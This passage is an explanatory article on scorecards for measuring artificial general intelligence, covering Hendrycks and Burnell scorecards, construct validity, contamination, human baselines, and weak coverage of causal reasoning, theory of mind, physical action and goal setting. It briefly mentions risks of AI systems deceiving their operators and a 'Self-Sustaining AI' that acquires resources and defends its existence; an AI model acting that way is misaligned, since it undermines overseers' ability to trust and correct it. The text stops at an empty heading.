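# Scorecards for artificial general intelligence and the abilities they measure poorly: causal reasoning, theory of mind, physical action and goal setting

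## What a capability scorecard for general intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks, rather than at a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test for it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defines it as intelligence at least comparable to a person's in flexibility and reliability. Another, much stricter definition requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

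AI systems' uneven abilities make the problem harder. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information from one session to the next. Nobody would expect that combination in a person. Testing only one of these abilities would give a misleading picture of GPT-5's general intelligence.

Several research groups have settled on a capability scorecard, a table that lists the abilities they think general intelligence requires and gives an AI system's result on each. Each row has tests that serve as a proxy for the ability and a comparison with people that sets the scale for the result. Some scorecards also add up the results into a single total.

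### One row, from definition to number

Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, adapted from a psychological theory of human cognition, and make each worth 10 points. One of these abilities is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without a learned routine and has five parts.

| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
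|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: drawing conclusions that follow from premises | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction: finding the rule behind a pattern | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind: working out what others believe and want | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation: inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 10 | 0 | 7 |

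Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define induction as the ability to observe a phenomenon and discover the principles or rules that determine its behaviour. They test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and works out which figure completes the pattern. They keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a drawn version and a version described in words.

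The score is based on the system's percentile, meaning the share of people it outperforms, averaged over the two sets. A percentile below 50 earns no points, 50 up to 90 earns one, and 90 or above earns two. The verbal and visual versions are each worth two points, so the row is worth four.

GPT-4 got none of the four points and GPT-5 got two, which count toward its 7 out of 10 for reasoning and its 57 out of 100 overall. This scoring loses a lot of detail. Systems at the 51st and 89th percentiles each earn one point. A 2 in this row could come from a model that is excellent with words and below average with pictures, or from one that is moderately good at both, and a developer would want to tell these apart. The comparison group is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by reference to a well-educated adult, but for this row they specify only "a human population".

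Newer models have overtaken both models in the table. A system that scores low in one row may still be strong elsewhere. By late 2026 the strongest systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mathematicians were using them to prove new results.

### Benchmarks, validity and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit for each answer that matches the correct number. The benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. That ability is the construct, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from performance.

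Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Measuring what Matters* from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Students sit it without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is decent evidence that a model can solve clever problems but poor evidence that it can handle large numbers, so reporting the score as "mathematical ability" claims too much.

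Claims of that kind often go unsupported. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, but no plausible amount of disagreement would change the conclusion that support is often lacking.

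A test score may also mean something different for a machine than for a person. A person's score on matrix reasoning puzzles predicts how well they will do on many other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation need not hold for AI systems, so they use the puzzles to measure only abstract induction, not general intelligence.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. In one GSM8K problem, Janet starts with 32 pens, 22 of them green, and adds several bags more. The answer is 98, and a model trained on the problem and its answer can give that number without doing the sum. If the 22 is changed to 23, a model that has memorised the answer will still give 98 instead of 99. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend small changes like this as a check. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress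 Toward AGI*, a scorecard proposal from Google DeepMind, prefer to keep the test items private. This does not fully solve the problem, because a model can still have been trained on thousands of public puzzles in the same format.

The last term is the human baseline, the results of a described sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school or its equivalent and who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory, so the system's results should not be compared with those of people who must answer from memory.

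### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Scorecards mainly measure capabilities, meaning what a system can do, rather than propensities, meaning what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favors one gender or age group when it assigns responsibility. Although the system could produce the best allocation, this bias repeatedly leads it to a worse one.

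The two call for different mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task depends on the system's capability θ and the task's difficulty b:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more capability always helps. More of a propensity does not always help. Offer a system a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply two curves:

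$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_1))\,\sigma(a(b_2 - \theta))$$

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the peak to 1. The probability of success forms a hill, high between the limits and low on either side. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount of the propensity is too much, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

To test this, they wrote questions easy enough that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. They then pushed six families of language models to show more or less of four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge. A propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves, the experiment is better evidence that the method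 can detect a tendency than that models have strong tendencies without intervention.

Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their ten abilities and recommend measuring them separately, because they bear on whether a system is safe to deploy. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering them. In practice, abilities and propensities overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues award four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements, but this is at least partly a propensity, because a model can make fewer of them by declining to answer more often.

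### From a phrase to a table

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would set off a new arms race. He meant systems that could rival the human brain and replace it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the phrase in 2001 and suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The two popularised a looser meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

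In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued that the field had been wrong to measure skill at particular tasks instead. Benchmarks had driven much progress because they are easy to rerun and the same for everyone, but engineers can produce skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays excellent chess must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill is evidence only that its programmers had that ability. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of unfamiliar puzzles that rely on little beyond the basic knowledge humans seem to be born with. His argument is a problem for any scorecard, however many skills it lists, and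 it helps to explain why later scorecards include rows for learning and for solving unfamiliar problems.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a scale for grading systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

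| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
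| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

To earn a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level in 2023 but was still rated Emerging overall. Physical skills add to generality in this scheme but are not required. Autonomy has a separate scale because people may choose to limit how independently a very capable system acts.

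Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%. They noted that failing a few ordinary tasks is enough to show that a system falls short of a level, but the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how hard the testers looked for failures. Others have objected to the scale itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat every system as either narrow or general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that those decisions remain linked to the company that wrote the scheme.

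Hendrycks and colleagues filled in the missing tasks in October 2025, with the ten abilities and the points described above. Burnell and colleagues followed in March 2026 with a different set of ten abilities and a stricter procedure for comparing systems with people. Because many of the tests did not exist yet, they presented a design illustrated with hypothetical systems. The next day, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, and social cognition.

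### What people want the tables for

Forecasters want a quantity to track, and policymakers want better evidence than a company's word about whether it has built AGI. Morris and colleagues also attach different risks to different levels, with mass job displacement at Expert and systems that could deceive their operators at Virtuoso and above.

Scorecards appeal to developers mainly because they help diagnose a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how engineers work around a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it enormous amounts of text at the start of each session. The product can then seem to remember. A memory row based on a test that spans separate sessions exposes this gap, which matters for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

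Another approach is to test systems on work that has economic value. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI acts largely on its own and does most of this work better than people, which has the advantage of using an existing yardstick. Morris and colleagues see two drawbacks. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and a system may be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing. Hendrycks and colleagues add that money is a bad sign of generality, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. However, nobody has yet shown how closely a result in each row of a scorecard tracks performance at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own ten abilities, and advise anyone about to deploy a system to test it on the actual job as well.

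## Choosing the rows, and which abilities get left out

A system cannot lose points for an ability that has no row on the scorecard, so the choice of rows partly determines the result before testing begins. Research groups have chosen their rows in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues started from statistics on human test scores, while Burnell and colleagues started from laboratory research on the mind. Others started from the demands of jobs or from what AI systems do badly.

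### Abilities found by comparing people

The ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and later added more abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and published a three-level hierarchy in 1993. Kevin McGrew, who merged the two models, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Since around 2000, nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one have followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

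The method behind it is factor analysis. Suppose a few thousand people take six tests. Three are verbal (vocabulary, general knowledge and reading) and three are spatial (rotating shapes in the mind, folding paper in the mind and finding a way through a maze). In this made-up example, any two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, and so do any two spatial tests, but a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only 0.3. A simple explanation is that two underlying abilities produce the six scores. One person's score on one test is then

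$$x = \lambda f + e$$

where f is the person's level of the underlying ability and λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as luck and skills peculiar to that test. With x and f on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. A loading of about 0.77 on every test gives the observed 0.6. For two tests of different abilities, the product has to be multiplied by the correlation between the abilities themselves, which must therefore be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. People who are good with words tend to be good with shapes, with plenty of exceptions.

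The method groups tests using only their scores, so nobody has to label the verbal ones first. Applied to hundreds of tests, it gives dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction. These cluster into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the correlations among the broad abilities point to a single general factor at the top. The analyst still has to decide how many factors to allow, and that choice is open to dispute. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, two critics whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, argue that independent analyses of intelligence tests often find fewer separate abilities than the theory lists.

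Hendrycks and colleagues note which CHC abilities each of their ten domains resembles. Eight resemble one broad ability each: reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing and auditory processing. General knowledge combines two broad abilities. Speed combines quick processing with quick reactions and, to a lesser extent, quick movement.

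The scorecard matches the theory less closely at the level of narrow abilities. Within on-the-spot reasoning, it links deduction and induction to narrow abilities in the theory, but it names no such ability for theory of mind, planning or adaptation, which together carry four of the domain's ten points. It also names none for the three points given for a natural and responsive synthetic voice.

### Abilities found by taking the mind apart

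Cognitive scientists can also identify an ability by studying patients with brain damage, rather than differences between healthy people. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words as fast as other people did and kept the skill for at least three months, although they forgot the words they had read. If damage can destroy one kind of memory and spare another, the two are at least partly separate. Burnell and colleagues cite this study when they list memory for skills separately from memory for facts and events. They also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and computer models of mental processes.

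The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. It also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones. An appendix divides each faculty into more specific abilities and briefly defines them. The definitions cover what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

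The resulting table differs from the CHC one in ways that would change a system's profile:

- Three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains concern memory. Burnell and colleagues have one faculty for it, with working memory filed under executive functions, because they think the split between short-term and long-term memory may be peculiar to human brains.
- Speed is worth ten points in the CHC-based scorecard. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it everywhere but give it no faculty, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.
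- Attention, metacognition and social cognition are whole faculties for Burnell and colleagues, and none of them is a domain for Hendrycks and colleagues.

Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including the CHC-based one, miss part of the breadth of human cognition. Their own list is broader, but no calculation determines the boundaries between faculties. They describe the ten faculties as a hypothesis about what a general and capable system needs. They think that some parts of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities that humans lack, such as perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

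### Lists that start from jobs or from shortcomings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help governments plan for changes in education and work. The indicators are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, the fifth representing full human ability. The OECD's experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level two or three on every scale. Two of the nine scales concern physical action, which makes sense for a body interested in jobs, since many workers, such as cooks and nurses, work with their hands.

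Another way to choose the rows is to list what AI systems lack. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) tabulated 15 qualities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 fell short of human experts, ranging from planning and truthfulness to originality and sentience. For each, he guessed the odds that AI would reach human level through more computing power and data, through the addition of existing techniques, or through new research. His odds were 40, 45 and 15 percent for self-direction, meaning that people "develop and pursue their own goals", and 5, 85 and 10 percent for embodied intelligence. These are one physicist's judgements about systems that newer ones have since overtaken, and he already regarded reasoning as essentially solved when he published the table.

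*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) surveys research on the weaknesses of language models and of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It sorts the weaknesses into five groups of three: keeping track of a situation over time, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning. The groups are based on themes that recurred in the papers reviewed, so a weakness that few researchers had studied, or that the survey missed, would not appear.

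Neither Aguirre's table nor this taxonomy comes with tests and human baselines, so they supply only the rows of a scorecard. A missing row also means something different in them than in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Aguirre may have left out theory of mind because he thought the systems of 2024 already had enough of it. Hendrycks and colleagues can't give that reason for a gap, because their list is supposed to cover what a well-educated adult can do, whether or not machines can do it yet.

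### Where the four abilities appear

Four abilities show how much the choice of method matters: causal reasoning (working out what causes what), theory of mind, physical action, and setting one's own goals.

| List | Causal reasoning | Theory of mind | Physical action | Setting one's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No row | 2 points of 100 | Motor skill excluded on purpose; one test of embodied reasoning, under vision | No row; planning toward a given goal is worth 1 point |
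| Burnell and colleagues | One line under problem solving; causal knowledge also listed under memory | One of three parts of social cognition | One line on motor control, under generation | One line on "goal setting and maintenance", under executive functions |
| OECD | No scale of its own | No scale of its own; closest is social interaction | Two of nine scales | No scale of its own |
| Aguirre | No row; closest is world models | No row | Row for embodied intelligence | Row for self-direction |
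| Akinrele and colleagues | Part of world modeling | No row | No row; closest is interaction with an environment | Row for goal formulation |

Only Burnell and colleagues name all four abilities, and they don't give any of them its own faculty. The full entry for causal problem solving in their appendix is "Reasoning about cause-and-effect relationships between events or entities." The appendix only defines abilities and leaves all tests for later.

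Combining scores can also hide a weakness in a single ability. Burnell and colleagues write that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all the tasks within it. The faculty of generation includes writing text, writing code, speaking, controlling a computer, using tools and moving a body. A system that has never controlled a robot could do well on most of these and score above the typical person in generation. Burnell and colleagues have not said whether a system without a body should get a zero for motor control or skip it, and the two choices would give quite different results.

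In the CHC-based scorecard, the embodied reasoning test is a set of questions about pictures. In the sample item, a photograph shows a suitcase with coloured lines drawn over it, and the system has to pick the line along which the zip should move, but doesn't have to move the zip. The test has no points of its own. A system earns two points for visual reasoning only if it gets more than 80% correct on each of five tests, including this one and one on reading clock faces. A system that does well on embodied reasoning could therefore miss the two points because it can't read a clock.

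Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain ten points for the sake of breadth and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They do not offer the weights as a ranking of importance, and the weights would be hard to defend as one. Transcribing speech is worth four points, twice as much as theory of mind, while correct English usage is worth three and planning is worth one. Anyone who reads the total without the profile is still relying on this weighting.

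In principle, a system could earn all 100 points without moving an object or choosing a goal. It is less clear whether it could do so without causal reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities on their scorecard depend on one another, and a system that could not tell causes from coincidences might well lose points in science or planning. The lower score would not show that poor causal reasoning was the reason.

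### Why these abilities are missing

One possible explanation is that factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone passes a test, the scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. If nearly everyone passes, the scores vary little. When a share p of people answer a question correctly, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them get it right and about 0.01 when 99% do. Almost every adult knows that a person who was out of the room didn't see what happened there, and that pushing a glass off a table will probably break it. Factor analysis will tend to miss abilities like these, although they may be the ones a machine lacks.

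This explanation fits the simplest forms of theory of mind and causal reasoning fairly well, but it fits harder forms less well. Hendrycks and colleagues take 87.5% and 85.4% as human-level accuracy on their two theory-of-mind benchmarks, so people do make mistakes on them. Some of those mistakes may come from carelessness or ambiguous questions, but others may reflect real differences in ability. People also differ in how well they can design an experiment or find the fault in an engine. Factor analysis can only group the tests that people have chosen to give, so an ability for causal reasoning might have emerged if psychologists had included enough tests of these skills in their batteries.

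The format of ability tests makes goal setting hard to measure, because the examiner supplies the goal, such as completing a pattern, repeating digits or finding the way out of a maze. A test-taker who pursued a different goal would get a low score. The data used to build CHC theory therefore capture very little of any differences in how well people choose worthwhile goals. Psychologists have mostly studied those differences as part of motivation and personality, using questionnaires instead of ability tests.

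The explanation does not account for the omission of physical action, because people differ widely in dexterity and CHC theory covers it. The 2018 version by Joel Schneider and McGrew, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, includes psychomotor abilities such as finger dexterity and steadiness of the arm and hand, as well as touch, smell and the sense of one's own movements. It also tentatively includes emotional intelligence. None of these became a domain of the scorecard. Hendrycks and colleagues list the omission of bodily abilities as a limitation, but they attribute the idea to Howard Gardner's rival theory of multiple intelligences.

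The scorecard includes theory of mind, planning and adaptation without naming a CHC narrow ability for any of them. Causal reasoning could have been added in the same way, so leaving it out was a choice as much as a result of CHC theory.

#### Minds and actuators

They do explain why they leave out motor skill. They want to measure what a mind can do, and they treat the quality of its sensors and actuators (parts that produce movement, such as motors) as a separate matter. The argument has some merit. Few people would call a person less intelligent for losing the use of their hands, and a test that marked down a brilliant system because its robot arm was cheap would be measuring the arm instead of the system's intelligence.

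But controlling a body is different from having one. If two surgeons operate through the same robotic instruments, and one sews neatly while the other tears the tissue, the difference must lie in how they control the instruments. A tester could likewise give AI systems the same robotic arm and the same task. Some systems would suit the arm better than others, so this would not remove every effect of the hardware, but it would answer most of the objection.

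Hendrycks and colleagues do not apply this distinction strictly. One of their hundred points is for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, for example to draw as many circles as possible in 30 seconds. They link this to a CHC ability called movement time, and allow a virtual mouse because they do not assume that an AGI must have a body. They also give points for reaction time, which depends heavily on the computer, and for the sound of a synthetic voice. They therefore test only the part of motor skill that a system can show on a screen.

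Burnell and colleagues count moving a body as generation, which they define as carrying out an action well, apart from deciding which action to take. They leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the first version because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour, though they note that all three would help a system that cooks or works in a factory.

#### Abilities covered inside other rows

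Another reply is that a scorecard can cover an ability without giving it its own row. Hendrycks and colleagues say this about social skills. They place cognitive empathy, or understanding what others feel, under commonsense knowledge, and recognising emotions in faces under image captioning. Theory of mind is worth two points under reasoning.

None of the sample items or required image recognition datasets obliges a system to read a facial expression. The sample question for empathy is whether people would typically get angry on learning that someone had burned children for fun. A system could answer that from general knowledge of what people condemn, without working out what any particular person feels. The sample images for captioning show a baby with a toothbrush and a ferret resting its head on a remote control. The datasets required for image recognition, ImageNet and a variant of it,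 consist of labelled objects and animals. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that their task descriptions define the rows, and that the examples and datasets only illustrate them. Testers could therefore add faces, but they could also give a system full marks without showing it any.

The same defence could be made for causal reasoning. The commonsense row includes a question about what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on a concrete floor. Another row tests whether a system can tell if events in a short video are physically possible, and Hendrycks and colleagues connect it with work on world models, the internal models a system uses to predict what will happen next. Their definition of induction also comes close to describing how to find causes. However, the rule in their matrix puzzles governs a pattern of shapes, and the solver can't change anything to see what effect it has. Knowing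 that bottles break is also different from working out why a new machine keeps breaking them. People usually do that by changing one thing at a time and watching what happens, which none of these items requires.

Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate each ability, so that developers can use a low score to identify what to fix. Testing an ability only as part of other tasks fails their own standard, even if those tasks are good.

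#### Abilities that belong to a different concept

Definitions also leave some abilities out. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after it. "Replacement AI" does almost every job better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. "Self-Sustaining AI" can run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. Some of the physical action and independent goal setting that one might look for in AGI therefore falls under these other categories. This is consistent, but it makes their AGI narrower than the term suggests to many readers, who would expect a general intelligence to handle physical tasks such as clearing a table.

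Another argument for leaving out goal setting is that it is a tendency rather than an ability. Whether a system starts its own projects depends heavily on what its developers permit, which is why Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. But permission to choose goals is different from the ability to choose them well. A research assistant with complete freedom can still pick a question that is trivial or impossible to answer. Akinrele and colleagues treat goal formulation as the ability to choose well, and judge that existing methods mostly find useful intermediate steps toward a goal that someone else has set.

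#### A shortage of good tests

Authors may also leave out abilities they can't yet measure. This is a weak explanation for leaving out theory of mind, since Hendrycks and colleagues name two benchmarks for it. It is a stronger explanation for leaving out physical action, because a test may need a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back.

A faculty can seem well tested even when one of its parts has hardly any tests. Burnell and colleagues say that useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, citing Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. An exam of that kind may be a good test of expert problem solving, but it does little to isolate causal problem solving, which their appendix lists separately.

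Goal setting is the hardest of these abilities to test, because a tester who specifies the right answer has already chosen the goal. One recent attempt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the games reward players who can set their own goals when the objective is unclear. Players must guess what to aim for, but each game's designer fixed the winning condition beforehand, so a successful player has discovered the designer's goal rather than set a new one.

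### DeepMind's competition for new tests

Google DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps by offering $200,000 in prizes for benchmarks. The competition, which Burnell and colleagues announced in March 2026, ran for a month on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, where entrants could try out their benchmarks on leading models. It had a track for each of the five abilities it targeted. The top two entries in each track received $10,000 each, and there were also four grand prizes of $25,000. According to one entrant, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the organisers wanted to address the fact that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may come from either.

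Two of the four abilities fell within these tracks, theory of mind under social cognition and goal setting under executive functions. Causal reasoning belongs to problem solving and motor control to generation, and neither of those categories had a track.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a winning entry in the executive functions track. Turn Bench has two families of simple turn-based games, each with four variants. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target changes partway through, and the player may have to give up the old plan. In the battle games, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to find out by trial which creature is effective against which. Some variants reverse this pattern mid-game.

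The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores would be. In one farm game, a Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then that it must finish what it had started, and kept building. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but kept checking worse ones until about turn 13. When the pattern then reversed, it stayed with the choice that had just stopped working. Both models had the information they needed but failed to act on it, which a quiz about planning would probably not have revealed.

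As a test of goal setting, though, Turn Bench covers only half of the entry in DeepMind's list. The game sets the goal and then changes it, so the player never decides what would be worth doing. The player has to notice the change and give up a plan that no longer works, which tests flexibility and the ability to keep the current goal in mind.

The human comparison was also small. Five people tried the battle games, and all found them easy. This suggests that the tasks are not unreasonable, but five people are far from the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues ask for. The winner acknowledges a larger problem, which is that psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test results to success at work, but little such evidence exists for language models. A useful benchmark should therefore either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when the wording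 and setting change, and the winner says Turn Bench does neither.

The prizes also drew complaints from people in the Kaggle community, who called one of the grand-prize entries "blatant AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The piece reports these complaints secondhand and is poor evidence about the entry itself. Using AI to write a benchmark would not make it invalid, and many careful researchers now do so. The serious worry is whether anyone checked that the winning tests measure the abilities they are named after. That takes much longer than the six and a half weeks DeepMind had planned between the closing date and the results.

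## Testing one ability and comparing the result with people

Burnell and colleagues propose scoring an AI system on an ability in three stages: test the system on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to people, and work out where the system's results fall among theirs. One narrow ability on their list is prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when a cue comes up, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. To test it, a researcher might tell a system at the start of a long editing job to add a date wherever a client's name appears, then count how often it does so.

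### Writing the tasks

Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate one ability, which the editing job does not yet do. A system might leave out a date because it forgot the instruction or because it missed the name, and only forgetting the instruction is a failure of prospective memory. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately, so the tester could also ask the system just to find all the names.

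Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private and want an independent third party to audit them and the results. They also ask for tasks in several formats, since a task's structure alone can raise or lower a score. They want the tasks to range in difficulty and include some that people find easy, because AI systems sometimes fail those.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let people judge whether a system can do them, rather than using a fixed set of test items. When they name a dataset, they usually treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient. A grader can therefore switch to a better test when the old one leaks or becomes too easy, and can refuse credit to a system that solves the printed examples but fails reworded versions of them.

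But the result depends on the grader. Two people can listen to the same synthetic voice and disagree about whether it sounds natural. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They expect people to publish their own estimates and readers to decide which ones are reasonable. This works for a rough picture of one system, but it makes progress hard to track. If one grader gives a system 57 points and another gives its successor 62, the second grader may just have been more lenient. Several graders could score each system independently and publish how often they agree. Agreement might well be low, since even Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers, who worked from a shared codebook, agreed only moderately. Fixed private tests mostly avoid relying on a grader's judgment, but outsiders have to trust the auditor.

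### Testing people

Burnell and colleagues compare systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This baseline is a compromise between covering the full range of human ability and predicting how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire in adulthood and through schooling. The same system would probably rank lower among university students and higher in a sample that included children.

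Most human baselines are measured much less carefully. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human results, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, enough to get the gist of a scene, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 people who took the main test online, where each question had two answer choices.

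| Time with the image | Question only after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the participant liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people tested under the hardest condition, but only 6 scored higher than people tested under the easiest. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. A researcher could change how many of these models count as "superhuman" by changing the instructions given to the human participants.

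Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest of the four conditions as a standard, because it is closest to how models take the test, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, their participants reached 60.6% at best, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two scores come from different sets of items and answer formats, but much of the gap is probably because participants could not zoom in.

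Some researchers take their human baselines from published studies. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents with behavioural experiments, does this for nearly all its human figures. Its visual recognition task is probably easier than the original, which used photographs, so an agent can look closer to human performance than it is. *RAIL* (2026), an audio benchmark based on CHC theory, uses new participants, but only 24. Each answered 100 of the 640 questions, an average of fewer than four people per question.

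In the last stage, the tester works out the system's percentile within the human sample. This makes scores on different tests comparable, but it can exaggerate small differences when a test is easy. If 90 out of 100 people add every date in the editing job and the system misses one, the system outperforms at most ten people and falls to the 10th percentile or below. The tester should therefore report the raw score next to the percentile.

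### Testing a model or a whole system

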